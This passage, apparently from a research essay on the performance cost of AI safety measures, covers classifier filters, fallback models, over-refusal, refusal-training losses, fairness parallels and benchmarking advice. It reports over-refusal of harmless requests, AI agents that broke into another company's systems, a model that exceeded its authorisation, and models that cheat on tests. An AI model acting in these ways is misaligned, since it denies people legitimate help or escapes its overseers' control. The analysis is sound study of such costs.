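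The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what content to allow or block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each rule, and the classifiers learn from these. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted topics essential for limiting over-refusal.

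An early prototype was designed mainly for security and refused far too many requests. The improved version blocked more than 95% of a set of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, compared with 14% for the model alone. On real traffic to Claude.ai, it would have refused about four more requests per thousand (0.38 percentage points). It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

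### How much of that cost a better design removed

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs. Computing is relative to their version of the earlier filter.

| Design | Computing | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
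| A small classifier first, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A probe is a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% of all requests for refusal.

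The redesign cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design to 0.05%. They contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which is nearly eight times higher, but the rest of that difference must have other causes, such as different thresholds, training data or traffic. The design that used the least compute also refused slightly more requests than the two before it.

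The saving in computing is much larger. If the earlier design added 23.7%, the later one, at 3.5% of that, adds about 0.8%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites a similar estimate from Anthropic of roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. These percentages also depend on the model behind the filter, since the same classifier adds a smaller share to a model that takes more computing to run. Even so, a more efficient filter would have avoided nearly all of the extra computing measured in 2025.

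Other safety checks may be more expensive. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment whenever outside customers have it use tools, and the company calls the computing cost significant. Without a figure, outsiders cannot compare this with the cost of a filter.

### One model released with two sets of safeguards

Most measurements of the alignment tax compare models trained differently. Two pairs of Anthropic models allow a cleaner comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says the two models share the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners in June and released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers. These screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers, and for work on building leading AI models.

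In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers one of these classifiers goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this fallback. Developers who use Fable 5 in their own software get a refusal unless they have set up fallback.

Anthropic's summary of test results gives separate scores for the two versions on four benchmarks. OSWorld-Verified tests how well a model uses ordinary computer programs, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well it works on a command line.

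| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On the first three benchmarks, the filters lowered scores by half a point or less. On Terminal-Bench, they triggered in 20.9% of trials, and Opus 4.8 completed those trials. The score fell by only 3.7 points because Opus 4.8 can also do most of these tasks, but that drop was 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

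Without fallback, the classifiers would have lowered the score much more. If every trial that triggered a filter had failed, and the others had succeeded at Mythos 5's usual rate, the score would have been about 70%, which is 18 points lower than without the classifiers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has many science and engineering tasks. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10 points.

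The gap depends on the fallback model as well as the filter. Suppose ten of 100 tasks trigger a filter. The main model could solve nine and the fallback model solves seven, so the filter lowers the score by two points. If the company introduces a main model that could solve all ten but keeps the old fallback model, the loss rises to three points, although the filter hasn't changed.

Fable 5.1 still falls back to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, although Anthropic has since released the stronger Opus 5. A stronger substitute would also be more dangerous. When Anthropic tested whether the models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

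Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of those trials. Anthropic did not publish cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, the public version, because its classifiers triggered so consistently on these tests that it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore loses almost 80 points on the Firefox test, by far the largest difference between the two models. This loss is intended, since the filter's purpose is to prevent such attacks.

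These comparisons measure only the effect of the extra filters. Both versions went through the same safety training, so Mythos 5 is not a helpful-only baseline, and the comparisons cannot show any ability lost in that training. Anthropic made a helpful-only version for its tests of dangerous abilities, but says it did not directly compare that version's performance with the final model's.

### Scores labelled "with fallback"

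When a filter passes some test questions to another model, the benchmark score measures the two models together. Suppose the main model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 65 right, and the fallback model answers the other ten and gets five right, for a published score of 70. If the main model would have got seven of those ten right, it would have scored 72 on its own, but a reader can't calculate that from the published score alone.

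Artificial Analysis (2026) therefore labeled Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback" in its June ranking. With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 60 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 56. The score of 60 is right for a customer whose own requests would also fall back, but it is too low as an estimate of the underlying model if the filters replaced any better answers.

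In September 2026, the Artificial Analysis listing for Claude Opus 5.5 was labeled "max with fallback" and showed a score of 58, the highest on the index at the time. "Max" is the setting that lets the model reason the longest. "With fallback" means that the score includes answers from a substitute model where the safeguards intervened. The score does not show how often that happened or how Opus 5.5 would have done without its filters. It also cannot be compared with Fable 5's 60, because Artificial Analysis changed the index between the two scores.

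Fallback also complicates rankings. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on the index in July, one point more than Fable 5 with fallback. But questions on biology and chemistry trigger fallback in Fable 5 and not in Opus 5, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those fields. The one-point lead may reflect lighter filters rather than a better model. Fallback complicates price comparisons too. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of an index task at $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback and $2.03 for Opus 5, but the higher figure combines the costs of two models.

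Some tests give no information about the main model. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, which computers can run but people cannot easily read. Anthropic did not report a separate score for Fable 5 in June because its cybersecurity filters block this kind of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, which describes several independent testers' difficulties, gives the fallback rate on ProgramBench as 100%. Anyone who ran the test through a public interface with fallback was in effect testing Opus 4.8.

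### Refusals that serve the purpose and refusals that do not

A refusal adds to the alignment tax only if the request was harmless, but published refusal rates rarely separate harmless requests from harmful ones. *Exstill* describes the 0.05% figure as the share of harmless queries that Anthropic's filter refused, but Cunningham and colleagues give it as a share of all queries, so it probably includes some correct refusals.

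The average can also hide a heavy burden on a few people. Suppose a filter refuses 500 of a million requests, and 100 of those asked for help with a weapon. The other 400 are over-refusals, which make up only 0.04% of all requests. But if all 400 came from just 10,000 requests about chemistry, the filter would wrongly refuse about 4% of chemists' requests. Over-refusals are likely to be concentrated in this way. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sends users of Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

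Anthropic's standard test of over-refusal uses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation), Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of them and Mythos 5 only 0.03%. The test counts requests that the model declines to engage with, so an answer from the fallback model presumably counts as a success, even if it is worse than the one Mythos 5 would have given.

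The Claude.ai system prompt affected the results of this test more than the filters did. It raised Fable 5's over-refusal rate from 0.01% to 0.49%, and its rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 96.9% to 98.5%. Opus 4.8, which lacks the extra biology filters, also had an over-refusal rate of 0.49% with its system prompt.

Filters block harmless requests for two reasons, which call for different remedies. A classifier may make a mistake, such as labeling an ordinary biology question dangerous, or it may correctly apply a rule that also covers harmless work. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity rules block activities that serve both attackers and defenders, so they stop some people who are trying to protect their own systems. A more accurate classifier would make fewer mistakes, but it would still block the harmless work that the rule covers.

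Anthropic made progress on both between June and September. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, and it blocks much less defensive programming. Anthropic also now lets anyone use the model to look for security flaws in source code. The model still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. Part of the over-refusal in June was therefore an apparent cost that later work removed.

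Some of the alignment tax remains by choice. Fable 5.1's filters still trigger more often than those of Opus 5 because Anthropic wanted a "wider safety margin" for a model more capable in cybersecurity. Researchers in the life sciences can apply for access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters. This lets legitimate users recover the lost ability, but applying takes time that benchmarks don't measure.

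### Partial answers instead of refusals

Another way to reduce over-refusal is to change what the safety rule requires. Refusal training usually teaches a model to either answer a request fully or decline it. This works badly when the same question could come from a worried parent or a poisoner. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe a different rule, which they used to train GPT-5. The model should give the most helpful answer it can without including anything the safety policy forbids. The rule applies to the answer's content and does not depend on guessing the user's intentions.

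For example, someone might ask which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed. A model trained to refuse might decline because the answer could help an attacker. Under the new rule, the model can say which products to keep apart and what to do after an accident, while leaving out quantities or methods that would help someone cause harm.

The older rule allows only a full answer or a refusal, while the new one also allows anything in between. With more options, the best permitted answer is at least as good as before. OpenAI found that the method made models more helpful and also safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that the remaining failures were less serious. Some of the evidence comes from comparing GPT-5 with the older o3, but those models differ in many other ways. The controlled experiments, which changed only the safety training, are better evidence,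 though OpenAI ran these too.

A partial answer is still a loss for a toxicologist who needs the missing quantities and has to look for them elsewhere. This loss may be harder to see than a refusal, because a test that counts refusals will record a vague answer as a success. Falling back to a weaker model can hide the loss in the same way, because it replaces a refusal with an answer.

### Training pauses and a shelved release

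Companies can sometimes trade one kind of alignment tax for another. Anthropic says it prioritized coverage over precision in Fable 5's filters in order to launch sooner. In Leike's terms, it accepted a larger performance tax for a smaller time-to-deployment tax. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also accepted delays.

OpenAI's delays in August followed a July attack in which its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra still began to reach customers on 3 September.

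Anthropic announced its own interruptions on 31 August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. For several weeks it had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It had also stopped cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups. Besides delaying training, these precautions hindered safety work, because stopping the evaluations delayed information about how dangerous the models were.

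Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that in September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

No benchmark records what is lost when a model is delayed or withheld. A model released two weeks late scores the same as it would have on time, or higher if its developers used the delay to improve it. A model that is never released usually has no public score, so rankings continue to list its predecessor. The difference between GPT-6.1 Astra and the model that customers can use instead may be larger than any safety tax measured on a released model, but outsiders cannot estimate it. Scores also leave out the staff time spent investigating an incident, the idle computers and the revenue lost during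 the delay.

The only part of a delay that counts toward the alignment tax is the extra time OpenAI spent because it was more careful than a company that cares nothing about safety. Even that company would have had to secure its systems after its agents attacked another business. It might also have held back GPT-6.1 Astra, since customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions. The length of a pause can also differ from the delay it causes. A two-week pause in training may delay a release by less than two weeks if the staff and computers can do other useful work, or by more if later stages have to wait. The published dates don't show how much time OpenAI's extra caution added.

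## What the fairness and alignment cases share, and where they differ

For each of the seven cases, the table lists the four choices that affect the measured loss in performance, the loss researchers first reported, and the loss that remained after later corrections.

| Case | Target | Baseline | Model class | Training method | First reported cost | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk scores | Arrest for a violent crime | Single risk threshold | Rules that jail 30% of defendants | Separate thresholds on one risk model | 4–9% more violent crime | Some loss, by proof; size unknown if arrests are biased |
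| School grades | Other people's guesses | Same network without fairness methods | Small neural network | Several fairness methods | Accuracy fell as fairness rose | None against actual results |
| Fairness methods retested | Survey records | Often a different base model | Four standard model types | Many methods, then adjusted thresholds | Large for some methods | Smaller loss, which grows as the permitted gap shrinks |
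| RLHF, 2021–24 | Standard ability tests | Usually the raw model | All parameters | RLHF, then RLHF with pretraining text | 18 points on SQuADv2 for GPT-3 | None on SQuADv2; 2–3 points on DROP and translation |
| Refusal training | Reasoning tests | Finished reasoning model | All parameters, then low-rank updates | Imitation of fixed refusals, then other methods | 31 points | Close to zero in the best runs, plus over-refusal |
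| Guessing and cheating | Tests with no credit for "I don't know" | Same model without a check | One finished model | None; the model compares two of its answers | 3–13 points of accuracy | None with a one-point penalty, but extra computing |
| Filters and delays | Benchmarks and real requests | Same model without extra filters | Filter plus substitute model | Separately trained classifiers | 24% more computing | About 1% more computing, some over-refusal, unmeasured delays |

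In most rows, the performance loss shrank when researchers changed one or two of the four choices. They changed the target for the school data, the training method for InstructGPT, and the model class or the examples for refusal training. The last column means different things in different rows. Only the pretrial case has a proof that some loss must remain, while the other rows show the loss left by the best method so far. Most of these are cases that somebody chose to re-examine, so the table can't show what share of a typical reported loss is only apparent.

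### The same two errors in alignment studies

Cruz and Hardt found that fairness researchers compared methods that started from different base models or met the fairness constraint to different degrees. Alignment researchers also make both kinds of comparison.

The comparison of refusal datasets by Huang and colleagues has the second problem. DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning score by 31 points and SafeChain by only 7, but the harmful score was 0.8% after DirectRefusal and 30.8% after SafeChain. To compare them at equal safety, the researchers would have to stop DirectRefusal training when the harmful score reached 30.8%. If reasoning had fallen in proportion to the gain in safety, the model would have lost about 15 points by then. It might have lost much less, because a smaller model in a later experiment got most of the safety gain from only ten DirectRefusal examples. SafeChain could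 even reduce reasoning more than DirectRefusal does at the same level of safety.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman largely avoided this problem. They saved each model after every pass through the training data and plotted the safety and reasoning scores of all the saved versions, so readers can compare two methods at similar levels of safety.

Unequal base models are also a problem. Huang and colleagues applied DirectRefusal to three reasoning models that other groups had built from the same chat model.

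| Reasoning model | GPQA before | GPQA after | Loss | Harmful score, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 23.2 | 60.4 / 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 15.2 | 50.7 / 6.3 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 | 34.9 | 14.6 | 29.5 / 1.2 |

After training, s1.1-32B and LIMO-32B scored within about half a point of each other and were about equally safe. s1.1-32B had lost almost 9 points more because it started with a higher score. Both losses are correct for their own models. But if one group had tested a refusal method on s1.1-32B and another had tested a rival method on LIMO-32B, the rival method could have seemed to reduce the score by about 9 fewer points without being any better.

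Research on the reverse problem, in which training for a new skill makes a model less safe, has similar faults. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) compares the published tests of two well-known methods for preventing this, SafeLoRA and SaLoRA. The tests differed in the layers trained, the rank of the update, the learning rate and the number of passes. They also used different harmful questions and models to judge the answers.

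Using models as judges adds a difficulty that fairness research mostly lacks. A gap in selection rates can be calculated by counting decisions, but a harmfulness score depends on how another model rates each answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained small chat models on harmless tasks and then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. A Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions often replied with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe even though a single letter can't help anyone do harm. On other models, a judge of harmfulness and a judge of refusals led to different conclusions about the same training.

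Xue and Mirzasoleiman judged safety with Llama Guard, while Huang and colleagues used a different judge and different questions. So their safety scores are not directly comparable, even though both groups trained models on DirectRefusal.

Errors like these are common wherever people compare complicated methods by their scores, so they are not evidence of a special link between fairness and alignment. Cruz and Hardt cite reviews that found weak baselines and overstated progress in research on search engines and recommender systems. The fairness cases are still a useful warning because researchers have studied them closely.

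### Why refusals and mathematics need not conflict

Demographic parity and accuracy conflict because they judge the same decisions. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, give a short proof. If a model selects the same share of groups A and B, then

error_A + error_B ≥ |b_A − b_B|

Here error_A and error_B are the shares of wrong decisions in each group, and b_A and b_B are the shares of people with a positive outcome, such as repaying a loan. In the lender's example, b_A is 60% and b_B is 40%. A lender who accepts 50% of each group must wrongly reject at least 10% of group A and wrongly accept at least 10% of group B. Accepting a larger share of both groups moves errors from A to B, but the two error rates still add up to at least 20%.

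The bound applies to every algorithm, however good its information. It sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates, so the effect on overall accuracy depends on the groups' sizes. With equal groups, accuracy is at most 90%, as in the lender's table. If group B made up 5% of applicants, a lender with perfect information could accept 60% of both groups and lose one percentage point of overall accuracy. All the errors would be in group B.

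The bound also depends on the target. For the employer, it is 20% according to the records but zero if both groups are equally qualified.

No comparable proof applies to refusals and mathematics, because harmful requests and mathematics problems are different requests. A program that recognised and refused every harmful request, and passed every other request to the original model, would have the same mathematics score as the original and a harmful score of zero. Anthropic's extra filters likewise left Fable 5's scores almost unchanged on several tests.

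The losses from refusal training therefore come from how developers train a model to refuse. The same parameters handle both kinds of request, and the model may fail to tell them apart. Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove some lower bounds in their simplified linear model, but these apply only to particular training methods. For example, if refusing needs ten equally important directions and a developer allows a rank-1 update, at least 90% of the original error on refusals remains. If the developer allows a higher rank than refusing needs, some loss on the old skill is certain. With exactly the rank that refusing needs, this second bound disappears, and the model can do both tasks almost perfectly.

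In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive limits for two strategies for preserving safety while a model learns a new task, and relate these limits to factors such as the similarity of the training data. Proven limits are therefore not unique to fairness, but these apply to particular ways of training, not to every possible model.

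A conflict is unavoidable when harmless and harmful requests are identical. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about a toxic chemical, and ten of them want to poison someone. A system that receives only the question must either refuse the 990 harmless people or help the ten dangerous ones. More training can't change this, just as a better algorithm can't distinguish between two defendants with identical records. The developer needs either more information about the user, such as proof that they work in a laboratory, or a wider choice of answers. OpenAI's partial answers widen the choice, but some of the 990 will still get less than they wanted.

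### Losses that developers intend

The Firefox test score measures both capability and danger, so no method could restore the almost 80 points that Fable 5 lost without also restoring the danger. Fairness cases have no close equivalent, because a lender who adopts demographic parity would want to recover the lost accuracy if the acceptance rates could stay equal.

Some of that loss also falls on security researchers, but nobody can say how much, because the test counts successful attacks and doesn't record who would have used them.

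### Which way the errors run

In the school data, the fairness constraint made predictions about students more accurate because it countered the bias in the guesses. Refusal training cannot improve a model's mathematics in this way, because it gives the model no information about the right answers. Correcting the answer key may still change the measured tax. Honesty is a closer parallel, because a model that declines to guess is changing its answers to the test questions themselves, and a better scoring rule can turn its apparent loss into a gain.

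People who know the history behind biased labels can often tell which group the labels disadvantage, though seldom by how much. But some faults in fairness data have no obvious direction. For example, Cruz and Hardt left the COMPAS records out of their study partly because earlier researchers had found "label leakage", in which information about the outcome gets into the inputs.

For language models, the direction of the measurement error depends on the test. Giving no credit for "I don't know" always favours the model that guesses more, and counting undetected cheating as success favours the model that cheats. The error is less predictable in coding benchmarks, because SWE-Bench Pro contained some tests that reject correct repairs and others that accept incomplete ones. These faults can make the alignment tax look too large or too small, depending on which tasks the safety training affects.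 They are easier to fix than faults in hiring records, since an engineer can rewrite a bad test.

### A geometric theory of the alignment tax

The alignment studies in the table measure a tax by subtracting test scores. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a mathematical definition based on a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in the space of such lists and each capability to another. Moving the activity along one of these directions increases safety or the corresponding capability.

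Let α be the angle between the safety direction and one capability direction. Training may move the activity by a distance of at most B, because developers usually penalise large changes. If capability changes by ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

This equation describes the Pareto frontier between safety and capability, along with points where both can still rise. Young also defines a tax rate:

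τ = ‖P_C v‖²

Here v is the unit-length safety direction, and P_C v is the part of it in the space spanned by the capability directions. The rate τ is the squared length of that part. With a single capability, τ equals cos² α. The table applies both formulas to one capability, with B set to 10.

| Angle | τ | Most safety gained with capability unchanged | Change in capability at the greatest safety gain |
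|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +10 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 8.7 | +5 |
| 90° | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 8.7 | −5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −10 |

When α is zero, Young's equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so each point of safety comes with a point of capability. The unavoidable trade-off is at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. Young instead places it at zero, describing the trade-off there as "linear and unavoidable".

The mistake may come from using the safety direction in two senses. In one passage, Young considers a dangerous capability that points the same way as safety and concludes that removing the danger means removing the capability. This makes sense if the direction points towards danger. But in the equation, moving along the direction increases safety, as it does in Young's result on negative taxes, where improving a capability helps safety.

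The tax rate τ has a related flaw, because squaring cos α removes its sign. Angles of 60° and 120° both give a τ of 0.25, although capability rises by 5 in one case and falls by 5 in the other. τ measures how much safety a developer gives up by holding capability exactly constant, since the safety gain is then B√(1 − τ). A high τ shows that safety and capability are linked, but the sign of cos α is needed to tell whether improving safety raises or lowers capability.

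The corrected theory implies that, near the maximum, a small gain in safety causes a much larger loss of capability. Suppose cos α is −0.1, a slight conflict. Pushing safety to its maximum of 10 lowers capability by 1, but stopping at 9.95 doesn't lower it at all. This is another reason to compare methods at equal levels of safety.

### Reducible and irreducible parts

Young also asks how the tax rate changes as models grow, and splits it into two parts:

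τ = τ₀ + R(d)

R(d) is the reducible part, where d is the length of the list that represents the model's activity. It arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into limited space, so some overlap by accident. If the unrelated capabilities point in random directions, R(d) is roughly their number divided by d. With 40 such capabilities and a d of 4,000, R(d) is about 0.01, and doubling d halves it. But R(d) does not shrink if the number of capabilities grows as fast as d.

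The irreducible part, τ₀, is the sum of the squared overlaps that would remain however large the model became. Young's examples are persuasive writing, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation, and advanced chemistry, which includes knowledge needed to make dangerous compounds. Larger models might therefore remove the tax on some abilities and not others. Young proposes measuring the rate for each ability across models of different sizes to see whether it keeps falling or levels off.

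That experiment would be worthwhile, but the paper does not include it. It would still have to establish whether the effect is harmful or beneficial, because τ₀ is also a sum of squares and a rate that levels off could reflect a lasting benefit. The word "irreducible" also needs care, because the overlap in this theory depends on the data and on a safety direction chosen in advance. Young acknowledges that the theory cannot show whether that direction captures what people mean by safety. A better definition of safety could change both the angle and the tax.

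*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) makes a similar division for fairness, between aleatoric discrimination, which comes from the data and limits what any model can achieve, and epistemic discrimination, which comes from developers' choices. The study estimates this limit, the fairness–accuracy frontier, from data and finds that the best existing methods are very close to it on standard datasets. It also finds that missing values make the frontier worse, so more complete records could improve it.

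Refusal methods are probably not very close to their frontier, given how much their results vary. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used low-rank updates to train models on the same refusals that had caused a large loss of reasoning ability under another training method, and avoided most of the loss. Young attributes this safety tax to an overlap between reasoning and safety, but an overlap in the original model can't by itself explain why one training method did so much more damage than another.

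Young concedes that the theory's agreement with earlier findings is weak evidence, since any theory with an adjustable angle could fit them. The theory applies only to small changes to a model and to average requests. Making a model resist people who deliberately search for weaknesses probably reduces its performance more.

Young's theory rests on more assumptions than Zhao and Gordon's theorem and requires more measurement. Zhao and Gordon's bound depends only on the share of positive outcomes in each group, while Young's frontier depends on directions inside a model that researchers have to estimate. The frontier holds only if those directions describe safety and capability well.

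### Whether small costs will stay small

Some alignment researchers think that even accurate measurements on current models reveal little about how large the alignment tax will be for much more capable systems. RLHF works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future system proposes a plan that nobody understands, its developers can let it act anyway or restrict it to plans that people can check. That restriction may make the system much less useful, because it could rule out the most effective plans. Waiting for human approval and limiting access to money or the internet would also slow the system down. Comparing two models' scores on a mathematics test doesn't measure these effects, because both models answer the same questions without needing approval.

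The Firefox results give the argument some support. A rule that blocked every attack would lower Claude Opus 4.8's score by about 9 points and Mythos 5's by about 88, so the same rule lowers scores more for more capable models.

Fairness research gives little reason to expect the alignment tax to shrink as AI systems improve. Equalized odds requires a lender to give up less accuracy as its predictions improve, but only because predictions can't be better than perfect. AI capabilities have no similar known limit, and a safety requirement that doesn't reduce a chatbot's performance could greatly reduce that of a system that runs a company.

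Other evidence suggests that the alignment tax does not inevitably grow with capability. In Anthropic's early experiments, large models lost less performance from RLHF than small ones did, and the computation needed for the company's filters fell by more than 90% in a year. But people could still judge most of those models' answers, so the results don't show what happens when people can't, which is the situation that worries the researchers. Young's theory can't answer that question either, because it describes small changes to an existing model, and larger changes may alter the safety and capability directions themselves.

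The argument is therefore a good reason not to extrapolate from a small alignment tax today, but it is not evidence that the future tax will be large. Such evidence would require comparing a system that must wait for approval with one that doesn't, on tasks where people struggle to check the work.

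## How to measure the cost of an alignment method

To measure the cost of an alignment method, researchers need a sound test, suitable models to compare and an estimate of how much the scores vary by chance. Official guidance covers parts of this, although it is mainly about testing what AI models can do. One example is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. *Best Practice* builds on a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

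### Check the questions that changed

Researchers should start by checking the test, because scoring answers against a faulty target can make honesty or a correct repair look like lost ability. The International Network advises testers to inspect questions by hand where possible and to read the models' full responses, which can reveal misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals.

Comparing a model's answers before and after safety training makes the check less work. A question that both versions get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the measured tax. Suppose the model answers 110 of 198 questions correctly before training and 108 afterwards, because it lost 12 right answers and gained 10. Reviewers can begin with those 22 questions, which account for the whole difference. They should also check a random sample of the others, because both versions can pass a test that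 accepts incomplete work, which can hide a real loss.

If an AI model grades the answers, people should grade a sample as well. That would have caught the one-letter answers that Llama Guard marked as unsafe.

### Use at least two baselines

With only one baseline, researchers can confuse the performance lost in turning a model into an assistant with the performance lost in making that assistant safe. They should report scores for both the model they started from and a helpful-only model. The helpful-only model should get the same training as the aligned model, including any extra practice like that in SAVeR², except the part that teaches refusals.

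The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Companies that sign up must give evaluation teams adequate access to their models, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". This access is meant to help teams find dangerous abilities that refusals might hide, but it would also let them measure the alignment tax.

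Where no helpful-only model exists, researchers can approximate one by modifying a safety-trained model so that it largely stops refusing. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with versions modified in this way. This is a good way to measure how much refusals and caution reduce performance. It can miss knowledge that the original model lost in safety training, because the modified version is made from that model and may lack the same knowledge. The modification may also damage the model. Yoon and colleagues therefore checked whether it harmed performance in some languages more than in English, and repeated the experiment by carrying out safety training themselves on matched models.

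### Compare methods at the same level of safety

A method can appear to have a low alignment tax because it does little to improve safety. Researchers should therefore test each method at several strengths and compare methods at equal levels of safety. In the invented example below, the model scores 64 in mathematics before safety training.

| Strength of training | Method A: harmful answers / mathematics | Method B: harmful answers / mathematics |
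|---|---|---|
| Light | 30% / 62 | 10% / 61 |
| Medium | 10% / 57 | 2% / 58 |
| Heavy | 2% / 45 | 1% / 55 |

When methods A and B both leave 10% of answers harmful, A loses 7 points and B loses 3. When they leave 2% harmful, A loses 19 points and B loses 6. But if one group tests A at light strength and another tests B at medium strength, A appears to lose 2 points and B 6.

Yoon and colleagues plotted safety and loss of helpfulness together for six languages. They measured this loss by how often an AI judge found the unaligned version's answer more helpful. In Chinese, the models gained almost as much safety as in English, but most of them lost more helpfulness. Qwen3 seemed to lose little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had less effect there, which would have looked like a success if the researchers had measured helpfulness alone.

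Researchers can test an alignment method at several strengths without training a separate model for each. They can save a copy of the model after each pass through the data, average the weights from before and after training in different proportions, or change the threshold of a filter.

### Tune both models equally

Researchers who test only one training setting, as Huang and colleagues did, can blame safety training for a loss of ability caused by a default optimization setting. Unequal tuning can also hide a loss. If researchers try 20 prompts on the safety-trained model and only one on the baseline, a better prompt may make up for the lost ability. Researchers should therefore give each training method the same number of trial runs, and give each finished model the same number of attempts to find a good prompt and a suitable limit on reasoning length.

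Equal effort can require different prompts. The International Network says scoring rules should always be the same, but that a test of a model's best performance may need a prompt suited to that model.

Researchers should choose these settings using different questions from those they use for the final score. The network calls not doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test, but says this is only a rule of thumb and the number of questions matters more. That split would leave about 50 of GPQA's 198 questions for the final test, doubling the margin of error, and only six to nine of AIME24's 30 problems. For small tests, it makes more sense to tune on other material, such as competition problems from earlier years.

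### Separate refusals from lost ability

Researchers should separately count correct refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers that got worse. Otherwise, they may mistake a successful safeguard for lost ability, or overlook over-refusal.

Yoon and colleagues used three sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. Refusals were the main reason for the alignment tax on the set closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe, but explained much less of it on the other two. On those sets, both versions often answered, but their answers differed in how practical and complete they were, which a count of refusals would have missed.

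*The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that, on questions about different cultures, refusals rose during training while accuracy on the answered questions did not fall. This suggests that the models still had the knowledge but withheld it. But accuracy on answered questions can mislead if a model refuses the harder ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After safety training, it refuses 20 hard questions, five of which it used to get right, and gets 50 of the other 80 right. Its accuracy on answered questions rises from 60% to 62.5%, even though it used to get 55 of those 80 right. Comparing the two versions only on questions that both answered reveals the loss.

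Testers should record whether safeguards were on, as the International Network advises. For a model like Fable 5, they would also need to record how often the fallback model answered.

### How much of a small tax is noise

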